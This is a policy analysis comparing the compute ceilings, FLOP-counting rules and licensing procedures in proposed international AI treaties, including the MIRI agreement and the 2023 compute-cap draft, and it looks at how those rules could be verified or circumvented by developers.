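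The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI agreement's ceiling and half of Aguirre's. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs have kept that pace since Grok 4, they reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026 and would exceed even the highest ceilings in the table. When Aguirre proposed 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2025, it was more than any known model had used.

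A fixed compute ceiling also affects more developers every year. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds. A treaty that aims to stop such training cannot raise its threshold, so the longer states wait to sign, the more companies will stand to lose business when they do.

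### How MIRI arrived at 10²⁴

MIRI explains its reasons for a ceiling more fully than any other drafter. In its view, the ceiling should let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Setting it too high could be fatal, but a ceiling lower than necessary gives up benefits.

Scaling laws do not show what level of training compute is dangerous, because they relate compute to loss and not to real-world abilities. They also assume fixed methods and data, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore starts from existing models. It judged that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, because companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and because OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation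 to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard, so it sets the ceiling below the frontier, although a higher one might also be safe.

The drafters call these limits a gamble. They are betting that nobody can build ASI with 10²⁴ FLOP using methods and data from before the agreement. Inspectors would hold training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a list of such methods. Nobody would check the methods used below 10²² FLOP, so the drafters are also betting that even illegal research will not make it possible to build ASI with so little compute.

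There is some evidence that older methods will not produce an ASI below the ceiling, since by mid-2025 dozens of models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, some with hundreds of times more, and none was an ASI. There is no comparable evidence that illegal research will not find methods that could, because nobody can test methods that a secret laboratory might discover. The monitored band could start lower, but MIRI also wants to leave hobbyists and ordinary computing alone. The 2023 draft starts its band at a tenth of the level, which would cover many more hobbyists and ordinary uses.

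People who want a halt for other reasons would choose a different ceiling. MIRI mentions those worried about job losses, who think even slightly better models than today's could do harm and would want a ceiling low enough to stop anyone from training one. MIRI mainly wants to prevent ASI and could in principle accept somewhat better models, but it does not know how much better would be safe.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

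All these limits assume that capability rises with training compute, that developers can estimate a run's compute beforehand, and that outsiders can find the chips. Each assumption has drawn objections, some of which are stronger now than when Miotti and Wasil wrote.

To measure how closely capability follows compute, Epoch AI fitted curves relating training compute to scores on standard tests, then used the curves to estimate the compute of models whose true figure it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly good for a proxy, given that models' training compute differs by factors of thousands. But Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so the test shows that compute predicts capability among models built with similar methods. Even among those, DeepSeek-V2, which used about 10²⁴ FLOP, scored like a model that had used 4.6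 × 10²⁴. A developer with efficient training methods can therefore stay under a ceiling and match a rival well over it.

Epoch AI left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 out of the test because they compute for much longer when they answer, which may change the relationship. Inference is now the most serious weakness of training compute as a proxy. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict inference, but only at an enormous scale.

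Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds, and her 2024 paper is the basis of Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*. Hooker argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, because other factors also affect it, and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in how they are regulated, but her point about risk is sound. A small model trained on dangerous biology could do more harm than a large one trained on novels. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Hooker's point about risk matters more for the 2023 draft, whose preamble lists human misuse as a danger, than for the MIRI agreement, which is mainly meant to stop ASI.

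Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds in the same year, accepted much of this criticism. They supported compute only as a first filter and wanted regulators to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, not "an end in and of itself".

A defence of compute as a filter does not carry over to a ban, because a filter that catches a harmless model only makes its developer pay for some tests, while a ban stops anyone from having the model. The drafters must therefore also argue that missing one ASI would be so much worse than losing many harmless models that a crude rule is justified. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger will find that persuasive, but someone who thinks the danger is small or distant will see a crude rule that does a lot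 of harm, and better evidence about compute as a proxy would not change their mind by much.

#### Estimating compute beforehand

Developers can estimate the compute of an ordinary pre-training run quite accurately. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with about 11 billion parameters on the same text, or a larger model on less text. Post-training is harder to plan, since developers often continue reinforcement learning for as long as it keeps producing gains.

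Training compute is easy to measure with access to the developer's records or chips, but outsiders' estimates are close to guesswork. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that might or might not exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even after an exhaustive search by specialists. It could not give a figure for several well-known models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which covers the EU, the United States and Britain, finds that the law in all three relies on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the reports.

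#### Finding the chips

In their companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil argued that a government could enforce a cap because only a few major data centres had enough hardware to train advanced AI. That was true of the frontier, but a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs far fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At half speed, which MIRI assumes in its cost estimates, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. A thousand H100s, in a building that draws about one megawatt, would take 23 days. A run that the MIRI agreement forbids could therefore easily be done in a facility that satellites might miss. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings. It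 has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A state could easily find some of these using powers of inspection that Epoch AI lacks.

Aguirre's ceiling is much easier to monitor. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly four months at full speed and draw around 100 megawatts. But a ceiling high enough for satellites to help enforce may be too high to be safe, and enforcing a safer, lower one has to rely on inspections, customs records and informers. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, and that a cluster of sixteen H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it gave this consideration little weight. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI hopes that somebody would notice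 within that time.

*The Closing Window* (2026) states that any training threshold can work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Distributed training, in which many small clusters share one run, could remove the need for large clusters, and better algorithms could make models trained below the threshold dangerous.

### How quickly a ceiling ages

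If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the ceiling produces what would have taken *rᵗ* times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from language models. Miotti and Wasil published their draft in November 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026, and 3 to the power of 3.1 is about 30. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP now produces roughly the capability that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then, which is somewhat more compute than was used for GPT-4.

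Newer estimates suggest a faster rate, though they disagree widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, still based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar capability from different dates and finds a median fall in compute of about tenfold a year, with individual estimates ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The paper calls its method "quite unreliable" and has few models to compare. The method can go badly wrong when two models come out close together. If one used a fifth of the compute of another released a month earlier, the method would calculate an annual improvement of 5¹², or 244 million, times. *The Closing Window* reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

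| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 was worth in November 2023 | Ceiling needed now to allow no more than 10²⁴ allowed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Threefold | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Sixfold | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Tenfold | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At a tenfold rate, the 2023 ceiling would have to fall below the draft's Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP to stay as strict as it was at first. A single H100 at full speed could exceed that lowered ceiling in about ten days. Even at the threefold rate, sixteen H100s could exceed the lowered ceiling in less than a month. Miotti and Wasil expected to lower their thresholds, and Article III acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. But after enough cuts, no government could enforce them. Koopmanschap and Barten reach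 the same conclusion by a different argument. They find that as the threshold falls, states first lose the ability to find hidden chips, while they can still monitor known chips and track new ones.

DeepSeek-R1 provides a rough check on the estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, so at that rate a model equal to it should have needed about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by January 2025. R1, released that month, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Either the rate was higher than threefold or much of the gain came from R1's longer computation at inference, which the training figure excludes. Either explanation would make a ceiling on training compute less effective.

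However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the usual estimate of algorithmic progress at 2.83-fold a year, or 22,000-fold in total, and argues that much of it may be a side effect of scaling. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, and later changed the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger runs. If this is right, part of the measured progress would not have happened without training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ceiling would become outdated more slowly once in force. The finding offers little evidence about the years after 2023, or about the time before a treaty takes effect, when developers are still free to scale up.

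Progress can also jump ahead of its average rate. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. If a similar invention appeared, an annual meeting to review the ceiling could come too late.

The 500-fold gap between the MIRI ceiling and Grok 4 roughly indicates how long the ceiling might hold if research continued. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 after 5.7 years, in early 2031. If they improved tenfold a year, it would take 2.7 years, until early 2028. Matching Grok 4 would not itself be a catastrophe, but it would use up the margin that supports MIRI's bet on older methods. The MIRI agreement, unlike the 2023 draft, would try to prevent this by restricting research into better methods. The restrictions would start only when the agreement did.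 MIRI chose its ceiling expecting that to take one to two years from late 2025, and one year has already passed.

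## Counting rules for training compute

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has no definite meaning until the parties agree which operations count as training, how to treat arithmetic at different precisions, when the count starts and stops, and which model each operation belongs to. Aguirre expects auditors to measure compute with little ambiguity, but only "once good rules for doing so are developed". The drafts with operative articles contain few such rules. The European Commission, which has to apply a FLOP threshold to real companies, wrote an annex of several pages on how to count compute.

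### FLOP and training runs in the drafts

Article I of the 2023 compute-cap draft defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations", and Article II bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil base the threshold on "the compute required to develop" a system but do not define a training run. Their definition of compute covers the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI. An inspector could reasonably conclude that testing a model during development counts toward the threshold and that serving customers does not.

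The word "required" causes more trouble. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a rival then shows that a better method would have produced the same model with 8 × 10²³. The company could argue that its model required only the smaller amount. Changing "required" to "used" would rule out this argument.

Scher and colleagues apply their limits to the training run, which they define as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many versions of a model and keep the best. The versions differ in settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in the network. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* has the same definitions.

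This wording covers almost any way of adjusting a model, including methods nobody has invented yet. It is much less clear about where one run ends and the next begins.

### Numerical precision

A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant decimal digits, or in 16 bits, which gives about three. Developers usually train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because chips handle shorter numbers faster and neural networks tolerate the rounding. A treaty therefore has to specify how much an operation in each format counts toward its compute limit.

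The MIRI agreement counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations in the developer's own format, "whichever is higher". It does not define "equivalent", but its formula for rating chips multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so the natural conversion treats a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones and an 8-bit operation as half of one. The 2023 draft has no conversion rule. The table shows the total inspectors would get for a run of 10²⁴ operations if they read that draft's definition literally, and the total they would get if they converted by bit length.

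| Format of the 10²⁴ operations | MIRI agreement | 2023 draft, read literally | 2023 draft, converted to 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 10²⁴ | 0 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit | 10²⁴ | 0 | 5 × 10²³ |
| 32-bit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Even with conversion, the two texts differ by a factor of two in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic under the 2023 draft and 10²⁴ under the MIRI agreement. The gap would be a factor of four in 8-bit arithmetic, which the 2023 draft does not mention. Read literally, the 2023 draft would not restrict 8-bit or 16-bit training, which Miotti and Wasil cannot have intended.

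DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every operation counts as one, that is three times the 2023 ceiling. If inspectors treated all the operations as 8-bit and converted them to 32-bit equivalents, the total would be about 7.5 × 10²³, and V3 would be under the ceiling.

Under the MIRI rule, a developer can never lower the count by using shorter numbers, but developers who need longer numbers reach the ceiling with fewer operations. A weather model trained with 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the ceiling, which would trigger the presumption clause unless the developer had an authorisation.

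The EU has the simplest rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Two inspectors would therefore get the same total without having to agree on how to convert between precisions.

Precision also matters when inspectors estimate compute by counting chips. A thousand H100s running at full speed for a week stay under the ceiling in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic they are about twice as fast and would exceed it, with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. To clear the site from the number of chips and hours alone, an inspector has to assume the shortest format the chips support. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate that sixteen H100s at half speed would reach the monitored band in 7.3 days. In 16-bit arithmetic it would take twice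 as long.

Some computers also do AI arithmetic on integers. *Estimation* explains that Epoch AI reports integer operations for some older models because those were the relevant ones. A 32-bit floating-point definition excludes integer operations. The MIRI agreement's raw count of operations "in the format used" probably includes them, although the term it defines is floating-point operations. In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes 16-bit operations as the standard unit and leaves the conversion factors for later.

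### Counting rules in domestic law

The EU's threshold for systemic risk applies to a model's cumulative training compute. As a general rule, the Commission expects companies to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Compute that the same company uses for further development, even after release, adds to the same total. A company must estimate the total before it starts the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring the total while it develops the model.

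California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* notes that California too relies on developers' own reports.

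New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute threshold and an additional cost test. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the distillation clause is more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to the final law.

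Regulators can tolerate some imprecision in these rules because a company whose model exceeds the EU threshold may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### One model under five rules

Suppose that a developer builds a model in 16-bit arithmetic and uses the following amounts of compute:

- 6 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training
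- 9 × 10²² on reinforcement learning afterwards
- 1.5 × 10²³ to generate private training text with a larger model
- 5 × 10²² to train a reward model, a separate network that scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- 2 × 10²³ on experiments that its researchers abandoned

The larger model had itself taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4.

| Rule | Compute counted |
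|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 6 × 10²³ for the largest run, with the other runs counted separately |
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Probably 6.9 × 10²³ or more, if 16-bit operations count in full |
| SB 53 | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| EU guidelines | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Aguirre's appendix | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The developer's own operations add up to 1.09 × 10²⁴, more than the ceiling in the MIRI agreement and the 2023 draft. None of the five rules clearly produces that total. The largest figure in the table is 35 times the smallest, so the choice of counting rule can matter more than the choice between some of the ceilings.

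Aguirre's total is so large because the appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts compute along every chain of cause and effect, as it does for the speed limit. The total includes the compute used to train the model, prepare its data and train any other AI that contributed to the data. A chain ends only where a person has significantly changed the input.

### Successive runs on one model

The MIRI agreement limits the compute used in each training run, but its Article IV has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then do ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run would be below its limit, but the finished model would have received a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each run, however, so they could refuse the later ones.

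They would have no such opportunity below 10²² FLOP, where developers need no approval. A company could update its model every day with 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply at about three-quarters of full speed. After a thousand days the model would have received 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company would never have filed a report. An inspector could object that the updates form one continuous "computational process", but the definition equally allows the company to count each update separately.

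The EU's cumulative total handles both cases because the limit applies to the model. The 2023 draft also bans systems rather than training runs, which suggests that all the compute used to train a system counts, but it has no rule for adding up compute across training stages. Aguirre would add the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the base model's total.

A cumulative count is harder to keep when models change hands. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

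The one-third rule is reasonable for deciding who does the paperwork, since training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, but it would work badly in a ban. A third of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, or 170 times the MIRI agreement's ceiling on all training. Under the Commission's wording, three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original training compute, and nearly double the total without any of them becoming the model's provider.

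Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI agreement sets a separate limit on post-training, at 10²³ FLOP. Because this limit is fixed, it is strictest for the largest models. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters could be trained on about 167 billion more tokens, but one with a trillion parameters on only 17 billion. A fixed limit therefore suits a treaty against dangerous models better than a relative one, although the MIRI limit still applies to each run separately.

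A different weakness of a plain sum is that some operations add far more capability than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

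The MIRI agreement's lower limit for post-training partly reflects this difference. But a developer who pre-trained a model close to the ceiling could still use a tenth of the total compute for post-training, roughly the proportion in Epoch AI's example. The limit would prevent much larger amounts of reinforcement learning, but not a gain like o1's.

### Abandoned experiments

Developers train many small models before a large one to find out which methods work. The MIRI agreement includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" in its definition of a run without specifying how large. If a developer tries fifty settings at 3 × 10²² FLOP each, the search uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is illegal if it counts as one run, but if each setting counts as a separate run, each could be legal with approval. The agreement has no rule for combining experiments that are not part of a search, and the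 2023 draft has no rule for experiments at all.

The Commission excludes compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments if they improved the model only through what people learned from them. Aguirre similarly excludes trials that a person judged and discarded. Both exceptions depend on human involvement. When software automatically picks the winner of a search, Aguirre's rule also counts the losing versions, since their results determined which model survived. A laboratory that let an AI agent run its experiments would have to count much more compute than one whose staff did the same work by hand, even if both produced identical models.

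Excluding experiments makes sense if the total is meant to indicate the finished model's capability. A failed experiment adds nothing to its parameters. It may add knowledge that makes the next run more efficient, but a FLOP count cannot measure that knowledge.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced. Epoch AI reports that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens.

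Under the EU rule, a company must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it discards. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used for the synthetic portions of a dataset. The objection has some force when a company uses one pool of generated text for several models, since somebody must decide how to divide the compute among them. But a company that generates text on its own chips can log the compute it uses, and it could avoid dividing it by counting the whole pool's compute toward every model trained on that pool.

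The MIRI agreement does not settle whether compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a training run. Generating text does not change any parameters, so compute used to do it beforehand seems to fall outside the definition of a training run. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces its attempts as part of the process that updates it, so those operations should count. A developer could therefore lower the count by generating text first and training on it later. Article IV requires developers to report all training data for runs in the monitored band, so inspectors would see the generated text, but they would not add the compute used to produce it. The 2023 draft does not mention synthetic data, but an inspector could argue that producing it was part of what the system "required".

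Aguirre's definition counts synthetic data most fully, but it would need an exception for public data like the Commission's. Many web pages now contain text written by AI models. If a hobbyist trains a small model on those pages, a strict reading adds the training compute of every AI that wrote them, except where a person has significantly changed the text. A single page written by a model with training compute above 10²⁷ FLOP would put the hobbyist's model above Aguirre's ceiling. The appendix also gives simpler approximations, but its example for ordinary training assumes that people created the data.

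### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to generate the outputs the student imitates, and to train the student. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student.

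When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher, though its rule on synthetic data may still count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Aguirre counts all of the teacher's training compute. For a student trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP from a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁶, the Commission's count would start at 9 × 10²³ and Aguirre's at just over 5 × 10²⁶.

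Neither the 2023 draft nor the MIRI agreement mentions distillation in its counting rules. Under the MIRI agreement, this student would be below the ceiling, provided inspectors approved the run and the technical body's list of permitted methods included distillation. The teacher's operations arguably belong to the same computational process if it generates answers while the student trains, but probably do not if it generates them the day before.

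Leaving the teacher's compute out of a distilled model's total creates a serious gap in a treaty that lets powerful older models stay in circulation. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is based on experience with models trained directly at that scale, and a distilled student can be much more capable than those models. Counting the teacher's compute would be too strict, since it would make every small model distilled from GPT-4 illegal. New York's 2025 text takes the more workable approach of treating distillation from a frontier model as a separate trigger with a lower threshold.

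The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, although Epoch AI points out that their quality directly affects how well reinforcement learning works. Under the MIRI agreement, training a reward model would count as a separate run. Aguirre would add that compute to the main model's total, because it influences the result.

### Merged models and sparse operations

Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no arithmetic and sometimes combines the models' abilities. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the merged models, as does Aguirre's chain of causes. Merging two models trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would therefore produce one counted at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

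The MIRI agreement has no clause on merging separately trained models. Averaging parameters is hardly "optimizing" them, so it may not count as a training run, and each original run was below the ceiling. The 2023 draft bans systems above the threshold, so it could cover the merged model, but only if "the compute required to develop" it includes the compute used to develop its parts. Either text could resolve this with a sentence on how to count a merged model's compute.

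Sparse operations are multiplications that a chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Nvidia advertises the H100 as twice as fast on sparse work as on ordinary work. The MIRI agreement rates chips, and therefore clusters, by their non-sparse speed. For training runs it counts "mathematical operations done", so a skipped operation presumably does not count. The 2023 draft and Aguirre's appendix have no rule for skipped operations, and the Commission does not address them specifically.

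A similar problem arises when a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it counts only the parameters used for each token, and 6 × 10²⁵ if it counts all of them. The Commission limits its version of the formula to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A treaty that relied on the formula would need the same restriction.

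### Measurement standards and error margins

No treaty draft specifies how to measure training compute. The MIRI agreement requires developers to submit an estimate of total FLOP before a monitored run but sets no margin of error. The closest things to a standard come from outside the drafts. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends principles for developers and argues that compute thresholds need clear standards to work. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the EU's research service, compares estimates based on hardware with estimates based on a model's parameters and also calls for standardised methods.

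The Commission accepts either approach. Under the hardware method, a company multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One language model in the guidelines took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at half of peak speed.

Companies may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a treaty adopted that margin, a company could report 8 × 10²³ FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁴, which would exceed the legal ceiling of 10²⁴. To be sure that no run exceeded the ceiling, inspectors would have to reject any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²³.

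Two honest measurements of the same training run can differ partly because they define operations differently. Chips often repeat calculations during training because repeating them can be quicker than storing the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes model FLOP, which count each unique operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. The Commission tells companies to leave out recomputation done to save memory, but the MIRI agreement's phrase "mathematical operations done" seems to include it. Repeating every forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, would raise the count by about a third, enough to put a run of 8 × 10²³ unique operations over the MIRI ceiling.

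Inspectors who lack the training code and data have to rely on outside measurements. In the test described in *FLOP around and find out*, a program estimated the compute of simulated training jobs on two older Nvidia chips, without access to the code. The median error was 10.4 per cent. When the experimenter altered the jobs to mislead it, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP appear to be under the ceiling.

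Tracking separate runs requires better records than most chips produce today. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could present parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. It sketches a log, kept by the hardware, that would add up FLOP across chips and identify data brought in from outside. The log could also record the compute used to generate synthetic data, if the parties had agreed to count it.

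Accounting errors matter most at large sites that mainly serve customers. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting as checking that declared uses add up to a high fraction of all the compute at a site. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in a year. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of that, the remaining tenth would be enough for sixteen training runs at the MIRI agreement's ceiling.

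## Licensing of large training runs

A treaty can regulate training runs that are large but below its compute ceiling in several ways. A run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, for example, lies inside the monitored band of all three texts with operative articles. A ban would forbid the run, while prior approval would require an authority's agreement before it started. A licence is prior approval that usually covers a firm or a type of work for some time, so the holder doesn't have to ask again before every run. Notification would require the developer to tell the authority about the run but not to wait for an answer. A duty on states to regulate would require each government to write its own rules for such runs.

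The 2023 compute-cap draft requires states to regulate systems in the band. Under Article II.2, anyone who develops or uses such a system must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". Miotti and Wasil list examples, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits, but each state chooses its own rules. A state could comply by requiring a year of audits or only a one-page form. Because the clause also covers use, a dentist's office that used a chatbot from the band would have to show that it followed the rules.

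The book draft falls between requiring only notification and requiring prior approval. A state must report a run in the band to the treaty's agency before the run starts, and the agency can refuse it. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice, but a state can appeal against excessive delay.

| Draft | Runs affected | Rule | If the authority never answers |
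|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Each state writes its own rules | Depends on national law |
| Book draft | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report to the agency, which can refuse | The run may start after 30 days |
| MIRI agreement | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | The run may not start |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence | The run may not start |
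| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Above a threshold yet to be set | Audits during development, with a power to pause | Unclear |

*A Narrow Path* starts its licensed tier a thousand times higher than the MIRI band, so it would not restrict the example run. Robert Trager and others, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues review, would license firms to train above 10²⁴ FLOP and let cloud companies refuse service to firms without a licence. A cloud company can check a licence much more easily than it can judge a training run.

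Notification could also be a step towards approval. In one path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China first notify each other of major training runs, and negotiate the full restrictions only after this has built some trust.

### One run under the MIRI agreement

Suppose that a Brazilian university wants to train a language model with four billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the run needs about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Article IV.2 of the MIRI agreement would take the university through these steps:

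1. Brazil's government reports the planned run to the technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The data would come to roughly eight terabytes. The body's staff read it under supervision, and a log records what they open.
2. The body may ask for more documents. It may also deny the run if its staff cannot see enough of the data.
3. The body approves a set of small changes that the researchers may make during the run, such as lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters.
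4. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. Each must approve in writing, and either may refuse or demand modifications. They may not take data or storage devices away.
5. The run starts. The body may request checkpoints, and it can order a pause if they show "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".
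6. The university hands over the finished model if the body asks for it. The body may test it to find out whether the agreement's limits need to change.

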